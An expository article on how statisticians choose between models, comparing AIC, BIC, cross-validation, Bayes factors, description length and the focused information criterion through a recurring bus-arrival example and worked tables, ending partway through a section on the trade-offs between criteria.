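# Is there a single scientific method for choosing between statistical models?

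## What choosing between models involves

Model selection is the task of choosing among several mathematical descriptions of the same data. For example, an epidemiologist decides which variables to include in an equation for disease risk, and an economist decides how many past months of data to use in a forecast. Statisticians have devised many formal criteria for such choices. The best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and cross-validation. Different criteria can lead to different models for the same data, and different analysts can also choose different models, which is why people ask whether one method could work in every science.

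In this literature, a model is a family of probability distributions or curves with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, the straight line y = A + Bx, plus some random scatter, is a model with parameters A and B. Fitting the model means finding the values of A and B that best match the data. Before applying any criterion, the researcher decides which models to compare. These models make up the candidate set, and no criterion can select a model outside it.

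### Why the best fit is not enough

In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2021) imagines a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The bus could be described as coming at roughly noon, or as repeating those exact times in a three-day cycle. The cycle matches the record to the minute and noon doesn't, so fit alone would favor the cycle, though hardly anyone would believe it.

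Statisticians usually score fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data. A higher value means a better fit. For the bus, suppose that arrivals scatter around their target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three minutes. The log-likelihood then depends only on the sum of the squared misses. It helps to add a third model between Norton's two, in which the bus aims at a fixed time estimated from the data. The best-fitting time is the average of the three arrivals, 12:01:20.

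| Model | Times taken from the data | Sum of squared misses | Log-likelihood | Expected squared miss on a new day, if the bus really aims at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 24 | −7.39 | 9 |
| One fixed time | 1 | 18.7 | −7.09 | 12 |
| Three-day cycle | 3 | 0 | −6.05 | 18 |

These models are nested: each smaller one is a special case of the next. Noon is one possible fixed time, and a fixed time is a cycle whose three times are equal. The larger of two nested models always fits at least as well, because it includes every curve in the smaller one. Norton's own comparison is between a straight line and a fifth-degree polynomial, which becomes a straight line if its four extra coefficients are zero. So choosing the nested model with the best fit amounts to little more than choosing the largest, whatever the data look like.

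The cycle forecasts the next day's arrival by repeating one earlier arrival, including all of that day's accidental lateness. The new day's own scatter adds to this, so the expected squared miss doubles from 9 to 18, as the last column of the table shows. Fitting the noise in one data set in this way is called overfitting, and it worsens prediction of new data.

Overfitting also happens at a larger scale. In *Interpretable and Predictive Models Based on High‐Dimensional Data in Ecology and Evolution* (2026), Jahner, Buerkle and colleagues built artificial data sets with known causes. In one of them, ten variables out of 10,000 influenced the outcome and accounted for 83% of its variation. The remaining 17% was noise. One Bayesian regression method, fitted to 150 observations, explained 97% of the variation in those observations but only 62% in 500 new ones. The excess over 83% came from fitting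 noise.

A smaller model is not always safer, though. *To select or not to select* (2026) notes that selecting from a set of nested models sometimes gives worse predictions than keeping the largest one, and it attributes the idea that dropping components avoids overfitting to "statistical folklore".

What a researcher would like to know is how a model would score on average over all the data the source could produce. This is its expected log-likelihood, a common measure of predictive accuracy. There is a principled reason to use this yardstick and not some other. Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, considers a rule that knows the true frequencies of outcomes and puts three demands on it:

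- If the rule picks at least one of two models from a longer list, then deleting the rest of the list should not change which of the two it picks.
- If one of two models is exactly right and the other is not, the rule should pick the right one.
- Extra observations that all the models predict equally well should make no difference.

Together with a technical continuity condition, these leave only one rule, which is to pick the highest expected log-likelihood. Scientists do not know the true frequencies and have only a sample. The log-likelihood on that sample overstates how well a fitted model will do on other data, and more so for flexible models. AIC and cross-validation are two ways of correcting for this.

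### What the model is for

People may want a statistical model to predict new data, identify the process that produced their data, or estimate a particular effect. The best model for one of these purposes may not be the best for another.

Sometimes researchers choose between models to learn what happened, with no new data to predict. Norton describes an archaeologist who has mapped all the bone fragments there will be and wants to know whether they cluster around one peak or two, which would point to one source or two.

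Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) gives the standard account of how much these purposes differ. For Shmueli, explaining means testing a causal theory, so the equation should match the theory as closely as possible. Predicting means producing accurate values for new cases, and any equation that does so will serve. A model of airfares based on the oil price of the same month may explain well why fares move, but it is no use for forecasting because nobody knows next month's oil price yet.

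The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the irreducible scatter of the outcome, the squared bias (the error from having the wrong equation), and the estimation variance (the error from having fitted the equation to a limited sample). Someone who wants to explain cares most about bias, while someone who wants to predict cares about the total and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

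The bus shows how this can favour a false model. Suppose the bus's true average arrival time is 12:01. The noon model is then wrong, and the model with one fixed time includes the true time. After three days of data, the noon model has an expected squared error of 9 + 1 = 10, where the 1 comes from its bias. The true model has 9 + 3 = 12, where the 3 comes from estimating the time from three arrivals, so the false model predicts better. After thirty days the true model's error is down to 9.3, and it predicts better. Shmueli gives the general condition for linear regression, which compares the estimation noise avoided by leaving variables out with the signal lost. Leaving out true causes helps prediction when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are weak, the predictors overlap heavily or the sample is small. So better prediction alone is poor evidence that a model is closer to the truth.

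Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) point out in *Model Selection Techniques* that a model chosen for prediction may be a "lucky winner" among several close competitors. This does no harm when the goal is prediction, since any of them would have predicted about as well, but treating the winner as a discovery about nature can be badly misleading. In the simulations by Jahner and colleagues, some methods predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed but did poorly at distinguishing the ten causes from the other variables.

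Estimating one variable's effect is a different task. Medical researchers often fit a regression with many variables and read every coefficient as the effect of its variable. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, point out that no reasonable set of assumptions makes all those coefficients causal effects at once. They give the example of a study of childhood asthma in Tasmania, whose final equation included the child's hay fever and eczema alongside the mother's asthma. If a mother's asthma affects her child's asthma partly by passing on a general tendency to allergy, holding hay fever and eczema fixed removes part of the effect of the mother's asthma. Estimating the effect of hay fever would require a different set of variables.

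Carlin and Moreno-Betancur checked 57 papers from a single month in three medical journals. Regression appeared in 36 of them, and they judged that 25 of the 36 misused it. They blame the "true model myth", the belief that an analyst should find the one model that best describes the data and only then interpret it. The sample is small and the judgements are their own, but the count suggests that analysts often choose a model without deciding what it is for.

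The choice of model can depend on the question asked, even when the question is a narrow statistical one. Claeskens, Cunen and Hjort (2026), in *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data in Ecology*, took counts of bird species on fourteen patches of high Andean vegetation and compared 113 models built from four measurements of each patch. Their criterion estimates how far off each model's answer to one stated question is likely to be. For the expected number of species on Chiles, the patch nearest Ecuador, it picked a model that uses only the distance from Ecuador and gives 38.9 species. AIC picked a model with eight parameters (39.8 species) and BIC one with six (33.7). When Claeskens and colleagues asked instead about the chance of finding more than 30 species, averaged over all the patches, their criterion picked a model that leaves out the distance from Ecuador.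 With fourteen data points the estimated errors are rough, so the example is more useful for showing that the choice depends on the question than for learning about the birds.

Choosing a model to improve an estimate can also make its confidence interval less reliable. Suppose several models are all valid for the same effect and equally precise, and the analyst reports whichever happens to show the smallest standard error. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) finds that, in a small sample, this falls to about 92% when the analyst chooses among four models and about 89% when choosing among sixteen. The loss shrinks as the sample grows.

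### Whether the truth is on the list

Much also depends on whether the candidate set contains the process that generated the data. If it does, the researcher could hope to find the true model, and it makes sense to ask for selection consistency, meaning that the probability of choosing the best model in the set tends to one as data accumulate. If every candidate is an approximation, a model can only be best for some purpose. Bayesian statisticians call the first case "M-closed". They divide the other cases by whether anyone can write down the true model, as *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains.

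Ding and colleagues show the difference in a simulation. They generated series of numbers and fitted models that predict each value from between one and fifteen of the values just before it. When the true process used three past values, the fit to the data in hand kept improving up to fifteen, but the model with three predicted new data best at every sample size. When they generated the data from a process that none of the models matched, the best number of past values kept growing with the sample size, so no one model was best at every size.

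In a further run, having the true model among the candidates made no practical difference when there was too little data. The true model, which used ten past values, predicted best only with 2,000 observations. With 100 or 500, a different model predicted best.

*Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) describes the assumption that one of the candidate models is true as often strongly unrealistic, since nobody can check it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) does without the assumption and treats each model as a procedure for making predictions. Ding and colleagues defend the assumption as an idealization, arguing that in many fields a stable, simple model turns up again and again, and that treating it as true does no more harm than other theoretical simplifications. Every candidate may also be bad, and a criterion that only ranks candidates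 will still put one of them first. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Model Selection* includes tests that can reject all the models on offer, a result Shalizi counts as informative.

### What a single method would have to be

A single clear method for choosing models would have to be general, working in any field and on any kind of data. It would have to be mechanical, so that two people with the same inputs reach the same answer without using judgement. It would also have to be reliable, usually making good choices, and give one answer instead of a shortlist.

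A method can easily have some of these properties. "Choose the highest log-likelihood" is general and mechanical and nearly always picks one winner, but the bus example shows what is wrong with it. An experienced specialist may be reliable without being mechanical. Norton recalls that when the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober wrote about AIC in 1994, their colleagues were struck that a preference for simplicity, which had seemed to require insight, could be part of a rule that anyone can apply. Some practitioners do not want such a rule. *Guidance on good practice in conducting scientific assessments in animal health* advises against a formal decision tree for choosing a type of model, on the grounds that it would never cover all existing models, experts would not agree on it, and it would restrict later working groups.

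Arguments about a scientific method for choosing models often conflate three claims. One is that some rule needs only the data, so that given the three arrival times and a list of candidate models, it would return the right one. A passenger who learned that three drivers share the route in strict rotation would want to reconsider the cycle, but such a rule could not take that information into account.

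Another claim is that good procedures exist once somebody has stated a goal and some assumptions. For the bus, the goal might be to predict tomorrow's arrival, and the assumptions might be that days are independent and the scatter is constant. The procedure can be relied on to choose well only for that goal, and only as far as the assumptions hold.

The remaining claim, which is about science more than statistics, is that scientists in every field and period judge theories by the same fixed standards, such as accuracy and simplicity. Such standards could exist even if nobody could turn them into a calculation. Good procedures for stated goals could also exist even if astronomers and biologists, or the astronomers of two different centuries, judged theories by different standards. Evidence against a data-only rule therefore does not settle the other two claims, and a criterion's success at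 forecasting does not show that a data-only rule exists.

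## What the main criteria measure and how they are derived

Most criteria for choosing models start from the maximized log-likelihood and add a penalty for each parameter. The size of the penalty depends on what the criterion estimates. AIC and cross-validation estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data. BIC and Bayes factors compare how probable the models made the data before fitting. Description length measures how much a model can compress the data, and the focused information criterion (FIC) estimates the error in one chosen quantity.

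### From the Kullback-Leibler distance to AIC

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed AIC in the early 1970s. Its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler distance, which measures how far a model's probabilities lie from the true ones. For a true distribution g and a model distribution f,

distance = average of log g(x) − average of log f(x),

where both averages run over the data x that g produces. The distance is zero if f and g agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair and a model gives heads a 60% chance. The distance is then ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020 per toss. Over 100 tosses, the model's log-likelihood falls short of the fair coin's by about 2 on average.

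The average of log g(x) is the same for every model, so the model nearest to the truth is the one with the highest average of log f(x), called the expected log-likelihood. The log-likelihood on the observed data overstates this average, and Akaike worked out by how much.

The mean of a normal distribution shows where the excess comes from. Let the bus's true average arrival time be μ, let single arrivals scatter around it with a known standard deviation σ, and let x̄ be the average of n observed arrivals. The log-likelihood of any proposed time m is a constant minus S(m)/2σ², where S(m) is the sum of squared misses from m. A line of algebra gives

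S(μ) = S(x̄) + n(x̄ − μ)².

So x̄ has a higher log-likelihood on the observed arrivals than the true time μ does, by n(x̄ − μ)²/2σ². Because x̄ is the average of n arrivals, it has a variance of σ²/n around μ, so the gap averages ½, which comes from fitting noise.

When x̄ is used to forecast n new arrivals, each arrival's expected squared distance is σ² from μ and σ² + (x̄ − μ)² from x̄. The expected log-likelihood of the n arrivals is therefore lower under x̄ than under μ by n(x̄ − μ)²/2σ², the same expression as before, which again averages ½. On average, the fitted model's log-likelihood is half a unit above the true time's on the old data and half a unit below it on new data, so its log-likelihood on the old data overstates its predictive accuracy by one unit.

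In the three-day example, the fitted time had a log-likelihood of −7.09 and noon had −7.39. If the bus's true average arrival time is noon, the fitted time gained that 0.30 by matching noise in this sample, and it will do 0.30 worse than noon, on average, over three new days.

With more parameters the units add up. Norton shows this in *Simplicity in Model Selection* by dividing a long run of coin tosses into d groups, each with its own chance of heads. Each group costs one unit, however many tosses it contains, as long as it contains a lot. Subtracting one unit per parameter and multiplying by −2, which is only a convention, gives

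AIC = −2 × (maximized log-likelihood) + 2k

for a model with k parameters. For the bus, AIC is 14.8 for noon, 16.2 for one fitted time and 18.1 for the three-day cycle, so noon wins.

When σ is known, the two halves are exact at any sample size. For most other models they are large-sample approximations. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, derived the correction for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. It is 2n/(n − 3) units, or 2.27 for 25 observations, compared with the 2 that AIC subtracts. A simulation with 100 million data sets gave 2.272. AICc, a version of AIC, adjusts for this small-sample error. For linear regression with normal errors, it adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC, where k includes the noise variance.

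Kitagawa also identifies a third component of the error, which reflects how typical the sample is. It averages zero, but its variance grows with the sample size. If the bus's true average arrival time is noon, this component is the same for the noon model and the model with a fitted time, so it cancels when we subtract one AIC from the other. The difference between two AIC values can therefore be informative even when neither value means much alone.

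### Does the penalty assume that the model is true?

Norton argues that the derivation works only because it makes a strong assumption, that the true distribution is one of those in the model. Knowing how a fitted model will do on average over all possible data sets requires knowing something about those data sets, and the assumption provides this. Several technical treatments state this assumption too. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) begins its derivation by assuming that the model covers the true distribution. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) assumes that the model is either correct or larger than necessary, and in practice accepts a model as correct if its fit passes a quality test.

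The assumption is awkward for a method of comparing models because, as Norton notes, it can hold for at most one of the candidates if they have no distributions in common.

In 1976 the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived the correction without assuming that the model contains the true distribution. The goal stays the same, since the Kullback-Leibler distance also makes sense for false models, but a quantity that depends on the true distribution replaces the parameter count. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) describes this quantity as combining the effects of complexity and of a wrong model. If the model contains the true distribution, the quantity equals the number of parameters.

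Fitting a normal distribution to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, shows how much this matters. For a fitted normal, Takeuchi's term is ½(1 + κ), where κ is the fourth central moment of the true distribution divided by its squared variance. The term is 2 units for normal data (κ = 3), the same as in AIC, and 3.5 units for Laplace data (κ = 6). In Kitagawa's simulations the actual excess was 3.87 units with 25 observations and 3.50 with 1,600. So Norton is right that a penalty of exactly one unit per parameter depends on the model containing the true distribution.

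Takeuchi's term can also be inaccurate, because κ has to be estimated from the data. With 25 Laplace observations, the estimated term averaged 2.59, far below 3.87. With 25 normal observations, it averaged 1.88, which is further from the actual 2.27 than AIC's 2.

The error in AIC's penalty often makes no difference to the choice. *Bandwidth selection with a frequency-domain version of the AIC* (2026) calls the assumption behind the penalty unrealistic, but reports that versions of AIC that drop it usually perform similarly. The penalties differ most where the model is most obviously wrong, and there the difference in log-likelihood is large enough to determine the choice anyway. In the Laplace example, the Laplace model's expected log-likelihood is 0.072 higher per observation than that of the best normal model. Over 100 observations, this advantage is about 7 units, compared with an error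 of 1.5 in the penalty. Over 10 observations, it is only 0.7, so the error could change the choice.

Norton's further conclusion, that AIC is designed to find the true distribution and that "predictive accuracy" undersells it, is harder to accept. If the bus's true average is 12:01, noon is false but after three days predicts better than a fitted time, and AIC would select noon about 78% of the time. Because AIC usually selects the false model in this case, and that model gives better forecasts, AIC is better described as a criterion for prediction.

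The derivation also requires the researcher to fix the list of parameters before looking at the data. Norton gives the example of someone who freezes one parameter of a two-parameter model at its best-fitting value and then presents the result as a one-parameter model. The log-likelihood is unchanged, the penalty falls by one unit, and the formula contains no check against this. With the bus, a person could look at the three arrivals, propose "12:01:20" as a model with no parameters, and get an AIC of 14.2, which is lower, and so better, than noon's 14.8.

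### Cross-validation and the share of data held out

Cross-validation estimates the same kind of predictive accuracy by fitting a model to part of the data and scoring its predictions of the rest. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the others, scores its prediction of the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data at random into k parts and leaves out one part at a time. Five-fold cross-validation therefore needs five fits per model, while leave-one-out needs one per observation.

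For the bus, the arrivals are −2, +4 and +2 minutes from noon. With the first left out, the average of the other two is +3, which misses the first by 5 minutes. Leaving out the second and third arrivals in turn gives misses of 4 minutes and 1 minute. The squared misses for the fitted time add up to 42, compared with 18.7 when it is fitted to all three arrivals. Noon has nothing to fit, so its total stays at 24 and it again comes out best. The three-day cycle can't be scored, because with one arrival left out it has no data for that day of the cycle.

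Leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC are generally equivalent in large samples, as the statistician Mervyn Stone showed in 1977. For the average of n arrivals, for example, leaving out an arrival multiplies its miss by n/(n − 1). This adds 2 + 1/(n − 1) on average to minus twice the log-likelihood, while AIC adds 2. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* notes that under weak conditions Stone's derivation links cross-validation to the more general form of AIC with Takeuchi's term. Cross-validation therefore does not need the truth to be in the model.

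Cross-validation also needs no parameter count or likelihood, only a way to score predictions. Ding and colleagues note that it does require observations that can be shuffled without changing what they mean. Ordinary cross-validation is therefore unsafe for a time series, where neighboring values resemble each other.

Holding out more data increases the penalty per parameter. AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter consists of 1 for fitting noise in the data and 1 for the loss on new data. Fitting on only part of the data makes the estimate noisier, which raises the loss on new data from 1 to the total number of observations divided by the number used for fitting. For the mean of a normal distribution, the total penalty is approximately 2 plus the ratio of held-out to fitted observations.

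| Share held out | Held-out ÷ fitted | Approximate penalty per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ten-fold) | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| 20% (five-fold) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 72% | 2.6 | 4.6, the BIC penalty for n = 100 |
| 88% | 7.2 | 9.2, the BIC penalty for n = 10,000 |

Ding and colleagues report that, in large samples, cross-validation behaves like AIC if the ratio of held-out data to data used for fitting shrinks to zero, and like BIC if the ratio grows without limit. The usual five-fold and ten-fold versions keep this ratio small and fixed, so they stay close to AIC no matter how large the sample is. To get BIC's behavior, an analyst has to fit the models on a small fraction of the data, which few people do.

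### BIC as an approximate probability of the data

BIC is derived from a different quantity, the marginal likelihood. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst gives each model a prior, a probability distribution over its parameter values that expresses what seemed plausible before the data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over that prior. A model with many parameters can fit many different data sets, but most of its parameter values will fit the actual data badly, which lowers the average. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes flexibility without an explicit penalty term.

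The bus shows how a penalty emerges. Suppose the prior spreads the average arrival time evenly over W minutes. As a function of the proposed time, the likelihood is a bell curve whose peak is the maximized likelihood L and whose standard deviation is σ/√n. The area under it is L × σ√(2π/n). Dividing by W gives the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

log L − ½ ln n + ln(σ√(2π)/W).

The more data there are, the narrower the peak, and the smaller the share of the prior that lies under it. Halving the width of the peak takes four times as many observations, which is where the ½ ln n comes from. A model with k parameters has a peak that narrows in k directions, so it loses ½ ln n for each. Multiplying by −2 and dropping the last term, which does not grow with n, gives

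BIC = −2 × (maximized log-likelihood) + k ln n.

Gideon Schwarz published the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. Its penalty per parameter is ln n, where n is the number of observations. This exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 once there are eight observations (ln 8 = 2.08), and it reaches 4.6 at 100 and 9.2 at 10,000. The derivation that Ding and colleagues give assumes independent observations, a well-behaved likelihood with a single peak, and a sample much larger than the number of parameters.

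If two models are equally probable before the data, the odds between them afterwards are roughly e raised to half the difference in BIC. The result is approximate because the derivation drops a term. That term stays the same size as data accumulate, so it has less and less effect on which model is favored, but it can leave the odds wrong by a constant factor at any sample size.

### Bayes factors and the choice of prior

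A Bayes factor keeps the term that BIC drops. It is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds between the models by it gives the posterior odds. It accounts for complexity by averaging the quality of each model's predictions over the parameter space, weighted by the prior (*Testing Order Constraints*, 2014). The prior therefore affects which model the Bayes factor favors, even when it barely affects the parameter estimates.

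Suppose someone records when the bus arrives on 100 days, and the average is 45 seconds after noon. If the standard deviation is three minutes, the standard error is 18 seconds, so the average is 2.5 standard errors from noon. We can then compare a model that fixes the true average at noon with one that lets it vary, under a bell-shaped prior centered on noon.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor |
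|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.1 to 1 for a different time |
| 3 minutes | 2.2 to 1 for a different time |
| 30 minutes | 4.4 to 1 for noon |

All three priors give nearly the same estimate of the arrival time, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the bus is meant to arrive at noon. A prior with a spread of 30 minutes puts most of its weight on times that the data rule out, which counts against the flexible model. Once the prior is wide, making it ten times wider multiplies the odds for noon by ten. An infinitely wide prior would favor noon whatever the data, though it may look neutral. In this example, BIC gives odds of 2.3 to 1 in favor of a time other than noon, close to the result for a prior as wide as the scatter of a single arrival.

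More data settle the disagreement. If the average over 400 days were still 45 seconds after noon, even the 30-minute prior would give odds of more than 1,300 to 1 in favor of a different time. Ding and colleagues therefore treat vague priors as a problem of limited samples, and say such priors have prompted recent research. But most scientists who compare models have limited samples.

The choice of prior over the models themselves can also turn one criterion into another. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, argue that AIC has a Bayesian justification under a "savvy" prior on models, which depends on the sample size and the number of parameters. They add that BIC has a non-Bayesian derivation. They therefore see the choice between AIC and BIC as one about assumptions and aims, rather than between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics.

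### Description length

The minimum description length principle treats model choice as data compression. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states that the best explanation of the data is the one that gives their shortest description. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so a model that gives the data a higher probability also gives them a shorter description.

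The sender of the message knows the best-fitting parameter values from the data, but the receiver hasn't seen the data, so the two have to agree on a code in advance. One solution, normalized maximum likelihood, is the code that minimizes the worst-case excess in message length over what the best-fitting values would give. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) gives the resulting description length as minus the maximized log-likelihood plus a complexity term that depends only on the model. The complexity term is the logarithm of the sum of the maximized probabilities of all data sets that could have occurred. A flexible model fits many possible data sets well, so its sum is large.

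Suppose 100 coin tosses give 38 heads. A fair-coin model needs one bit per toss, or 100 bits. A model with an adjustable chance of heads needs 95.8 bits at its best-fitting value of 0.38, plus a complexity term of 3.7 bits. That term is the base-2 logarithm of 13.2, the sum of the best-fit probabilities of all possible sequences. The total is 99.5 bits, so the adjustable model wins by half a bit. With 39 heads, it would lose by a fraction of a bit.

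For the same coin, Norton computes that AIC selects the fair-coin model if there are between 43 and 57 heads in 100 tosses. The same calculation gives a wider range for the other criteria.

| Criterion | Heads in 100 tosses for which the fair coin wins |
|---|---|
| AIC | 43 to 57 |
| BIC | 40 to 60 |
| Bayes factor, all chances of heads equally likely beforehand | 40 to 60 |
| Description length | 39 to 61 |

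Description length looks like BIC here, but *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* rejects the common view that the two are equivalent. If the number of parameters is close to the number of observations, an extra parameter adds much less to the complexity term than BIC's ½ ln n, and the two criteria tend to select quite different models. The tutorial also denies that the principle is a special case of Bayesian inference. *Testing Order Constraints* notes, however, that in large samples normalized maximum likelihood becomes indistinguishable from a Bayes factor with Jeffreys' prior, which is calculated from the model itself.

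### Scoring a model for one question

All these criteria score a model as a whole. The focused information criterion, which Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced in 2003, instead scores it for one quantity, such as a particular patient's risk of disease. For the bird counts from the Andes, it selected different models for different questions. Claeskens and Hjort review the method in *Focused Information Criteria* (2026).

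The analyst first names the quantity, called the focus. Each candidate model yields its own value for the focus. The criterion estimates the squared bias and the variance of that value and adds them up to get its expected squared error:

FIC = estimated squared bias + estimated variance.

To estimate a small model's bias, analysts typically assume that the largest model is true and subtract its estimate from the small model's. This difference is noisy, so its square overestimates the squared bias on average. Analysts therefore subtract the variance of the difference from its square, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

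When two models differ by one parameter, leaving it out gives a better estimate as long as its true value is within one standard error of the value that the small model assumes. If the bus's true average is 12:01, noon is the better estimate for up to nine days of data, because the standard error of the average is then 3/√9 = 1 minute. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) restates the rule in terms of testing. The small model is better if a test at the 5% level would have no more than a 17% chance of detecting that it is wrong. So an analyst who uses the small model until a test rejects it will often keep using it for too long.

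The analyst has only an estimate of the parameter, and the estimate's squared distance from the value assumed by the smaller model is too large by one squared standard error on average. The rule is therefore to leave the parameter out if the estimate is within √2 standard errors of that value. For large samples this is exactly AIC's rule, as Claeskens and Hjort point out. With two or more extra parameters, the two criteria differ, and AIC corresponds to an average of FIC over many quantities with a particular set of weights. In linear regression, those weights treat the expected outcome of every case in the data as equally important, so an analyst who uses AIC adopts that priority even without choosing it deliberately.

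Claeskens and Hjort illustrate the difference with a study of 691 people with type 1 diabetes in Wisconsin, of whom 134 had moderate to severe damage to the retina. Every model included the time since diagnosis and whether the patient had macular edema, swelling at the center of the retina. Five other variables were optional, giving 32 possible models. AIC selected the model that adds pulse rate and protein in the urine. They then estimated the risk of retinal damage for four kinds of men, all with a high body-mass index and a high pulse rate.

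| Macular edema | Protein in urine | Variables in the model that FIC selects | Estimated risk | Range over all 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Body-mass index | 13% | 10–20% |
| No | Yes | Pulse rate, urine protein | 30% | 11–34% |
| Yes | No | Glycosylated hemoglobin (long-term blood sugar) | 55% | 46–69% |
| Yes | Yes | Pulse rate, urine protein | 78% | 55–81% |

FIC and AIC agree for two of the four men. The choice of model matters for all four, and the estimates for the second man differ by a factor of three. However, the gain from using FIC instead of AIC can be small. When Claeskens and Hjort averaged over the 25 patients in the data who had edema and no urine protein, the best model had an estimated error of 0.0858, and AIC's model had 0.0859. FIC also takes more work, because it needs a stated question and a formula for each model's bias, while AIC and BIC need only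 the maximized log-likelihood and the parameter count.

### One pair of models, several answers

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and two models. Model A has 3 parameters and a maximized log-likelihood of −150. Model B contains A as a special case, has 5 parameters and reaches −147. The analyst has to decide whether a gain of 3 units of log-likelihood justifies two more parameters.

| | Model A | Model B | Model selected |
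|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 300 + 2 × 3 = 306 | 294 + 2 × 5 = 304 | B |
| BIC | 300 + 4.605 × 3 = 313.8 | 294 + 4.605 × 5 = 317.0 | A |

The difference in BIC is 3.2, so the odds for A are about e^1.6, or 5 to 1, if the two models were equally probable to begin with. A classical likelihood-ratio test gives the probability of a gain at least this large if A were true. Twice the gain is 6, and with two extra parameters the probability is e^(−6/2) = 0.0498, so the test narrowly rejects A at the conventional 5% level.

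The three methods compare the same number, 6, with different thresholds. It must exceed 4 for AIC, 5.99 for the test and, with 100 observations, 9.21 for BIC. If A is true, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 13.5% for AIC, 5% for the test and 1% for BIC. With two extra parameters, BIC's chance is always 1/n, so BIC becomes stricter as the sample grows, while AIC's chance of adding two useless parameters stays at 13.5%.

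If the log-likelihoods were still −150 and −147, B would have the lower BIC only if 2 ln n were less than 6, which means n below e³, or about 20. This is a thought experiment, since log-likelihoods normally change with the sample size, but it shows that the sample size determines whether a gain of 3 units is enough to favor B. BIC would favor B with 15 observations and A with 100, and with 10,000 the odds for A would be about 500 to 1.

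Cross-validation would probably select the same model as AIC here. For a normal mean, its penalty per parameter is 2 plus the ratio of held-out to fitted data. If the same formula applies here, the penalty for two parameters is below 6 when the analyst holds out less than half the data. Five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation would then select B on average, although the result in any one data set also depends on the random split.

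AICc adds a small-sample correction to AIC. If A and B are linear regressions with normal errors, AICc with 100 observations is 306.3 for A and 304.6 for B, so it selects B, as AIC does, while BIC selects A. With the same log-likelihoods and 25 observations or fewer, AICc selects A. With 15 observations, BIC selects B. BIC therefore fits its common description as the criterion that favors simpler models only when the sample is large enough.

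An analyst can also reconcile the two criteria by changing the prior odds. In this example, Burnham and Anderson's "savvy" prior would make B about 13.5 times as probable as A before the data. BIC's odds of 5 to 1 for A then become 2.7 to 1 for B, which is what AIC's difference of 2 implies. Someone who starts with even odds should use BIC to judge which model is more probable. Someone who wants to forecast the next observation has a reason to prefer AIC, and a theorem shows that no criterion can combine the full strengths of both. FIC cannot rank A and B from these numbers because the analyst has not specified a quantity to estimate.

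## A theorem that no criterion is best for every goal

A theorem from 2005 shows that no criterion, including any alternative to AIC and BIC, can both find the true model and predict as well as possible in the worst case. Some criteria can do both under a weaker definition of predicting as well as possible.

### Three standards for a selection method

Statisticians judge selection methods mainly by three properties, all of which describe what happens as the number of observations n grows.

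In symbols, selection consistency is

P(selected model = best model) → 1.

If some candidates contain the true distribution, the best model is normally the smallest of them.

Asymptotic efficiency is about prediction. Let L(m) be the excess loss of model m, meaning how much worse it predicts new data, once fitted, than the true distribution would. A method is asymptotically efficient if

(smallest L(m) among the candidates) ÷ L(selected model) → 1.

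Subtracting the true distribution's loss makes this a demanding standard. Ding and colleagues give an example in which each value in a series depends on the two before it. In large samples, a model that uses three past values has almost the same total prediction error as the true model, because nearly all of that error is unavoidable noise. But the ratio of excess losses is only 2/3.

Minimax-rate optimality is about the worst case. In regression, the target is the function f that gives the average outcome for each value of the explanatory variables. Let R(f, n) be the expected squared error in estimating f after selecting and fitting a model, averaged over the n data points. A method is minimax-rate optimal if, for some constant C,

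max over f of R(f, n) ≤ C × (the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve).

When the true function belongs to a regression model with a fixed number of parameters, the smallest achievable worst-case error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size. A method matches this rate only if n times its worst-case error stays below some fixed number.

| Property | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
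| Consistent when a candidate is true | No | Yes |
| Efficient when a candidate is true | No | Yes |
| Efficient when no candidate is true | Yes | No |
| Minimax-rate optimal | Yes | No |

### What each criterion gives up

Suppose the bus's true average arrival time is noon, and an analyst compares the noon model with the model that has a fitted time. AIC selects the fitted time if the observed average is more than √2 (about 1.41) standard errors from noon. That happens 15.7% of the time, regardless of how many days of data there are, because the average's typical distance from noon shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) gives the same figure, about 16%, for equations with one superfluous term.

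For BIC, the threshold is √(ln n) standard errors. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015) calculate in *Bridging AIC and BIC* that this gives a 3.2% chance of keeping a useless parameter with 100 observations and a 0.24% chance with 10,000.

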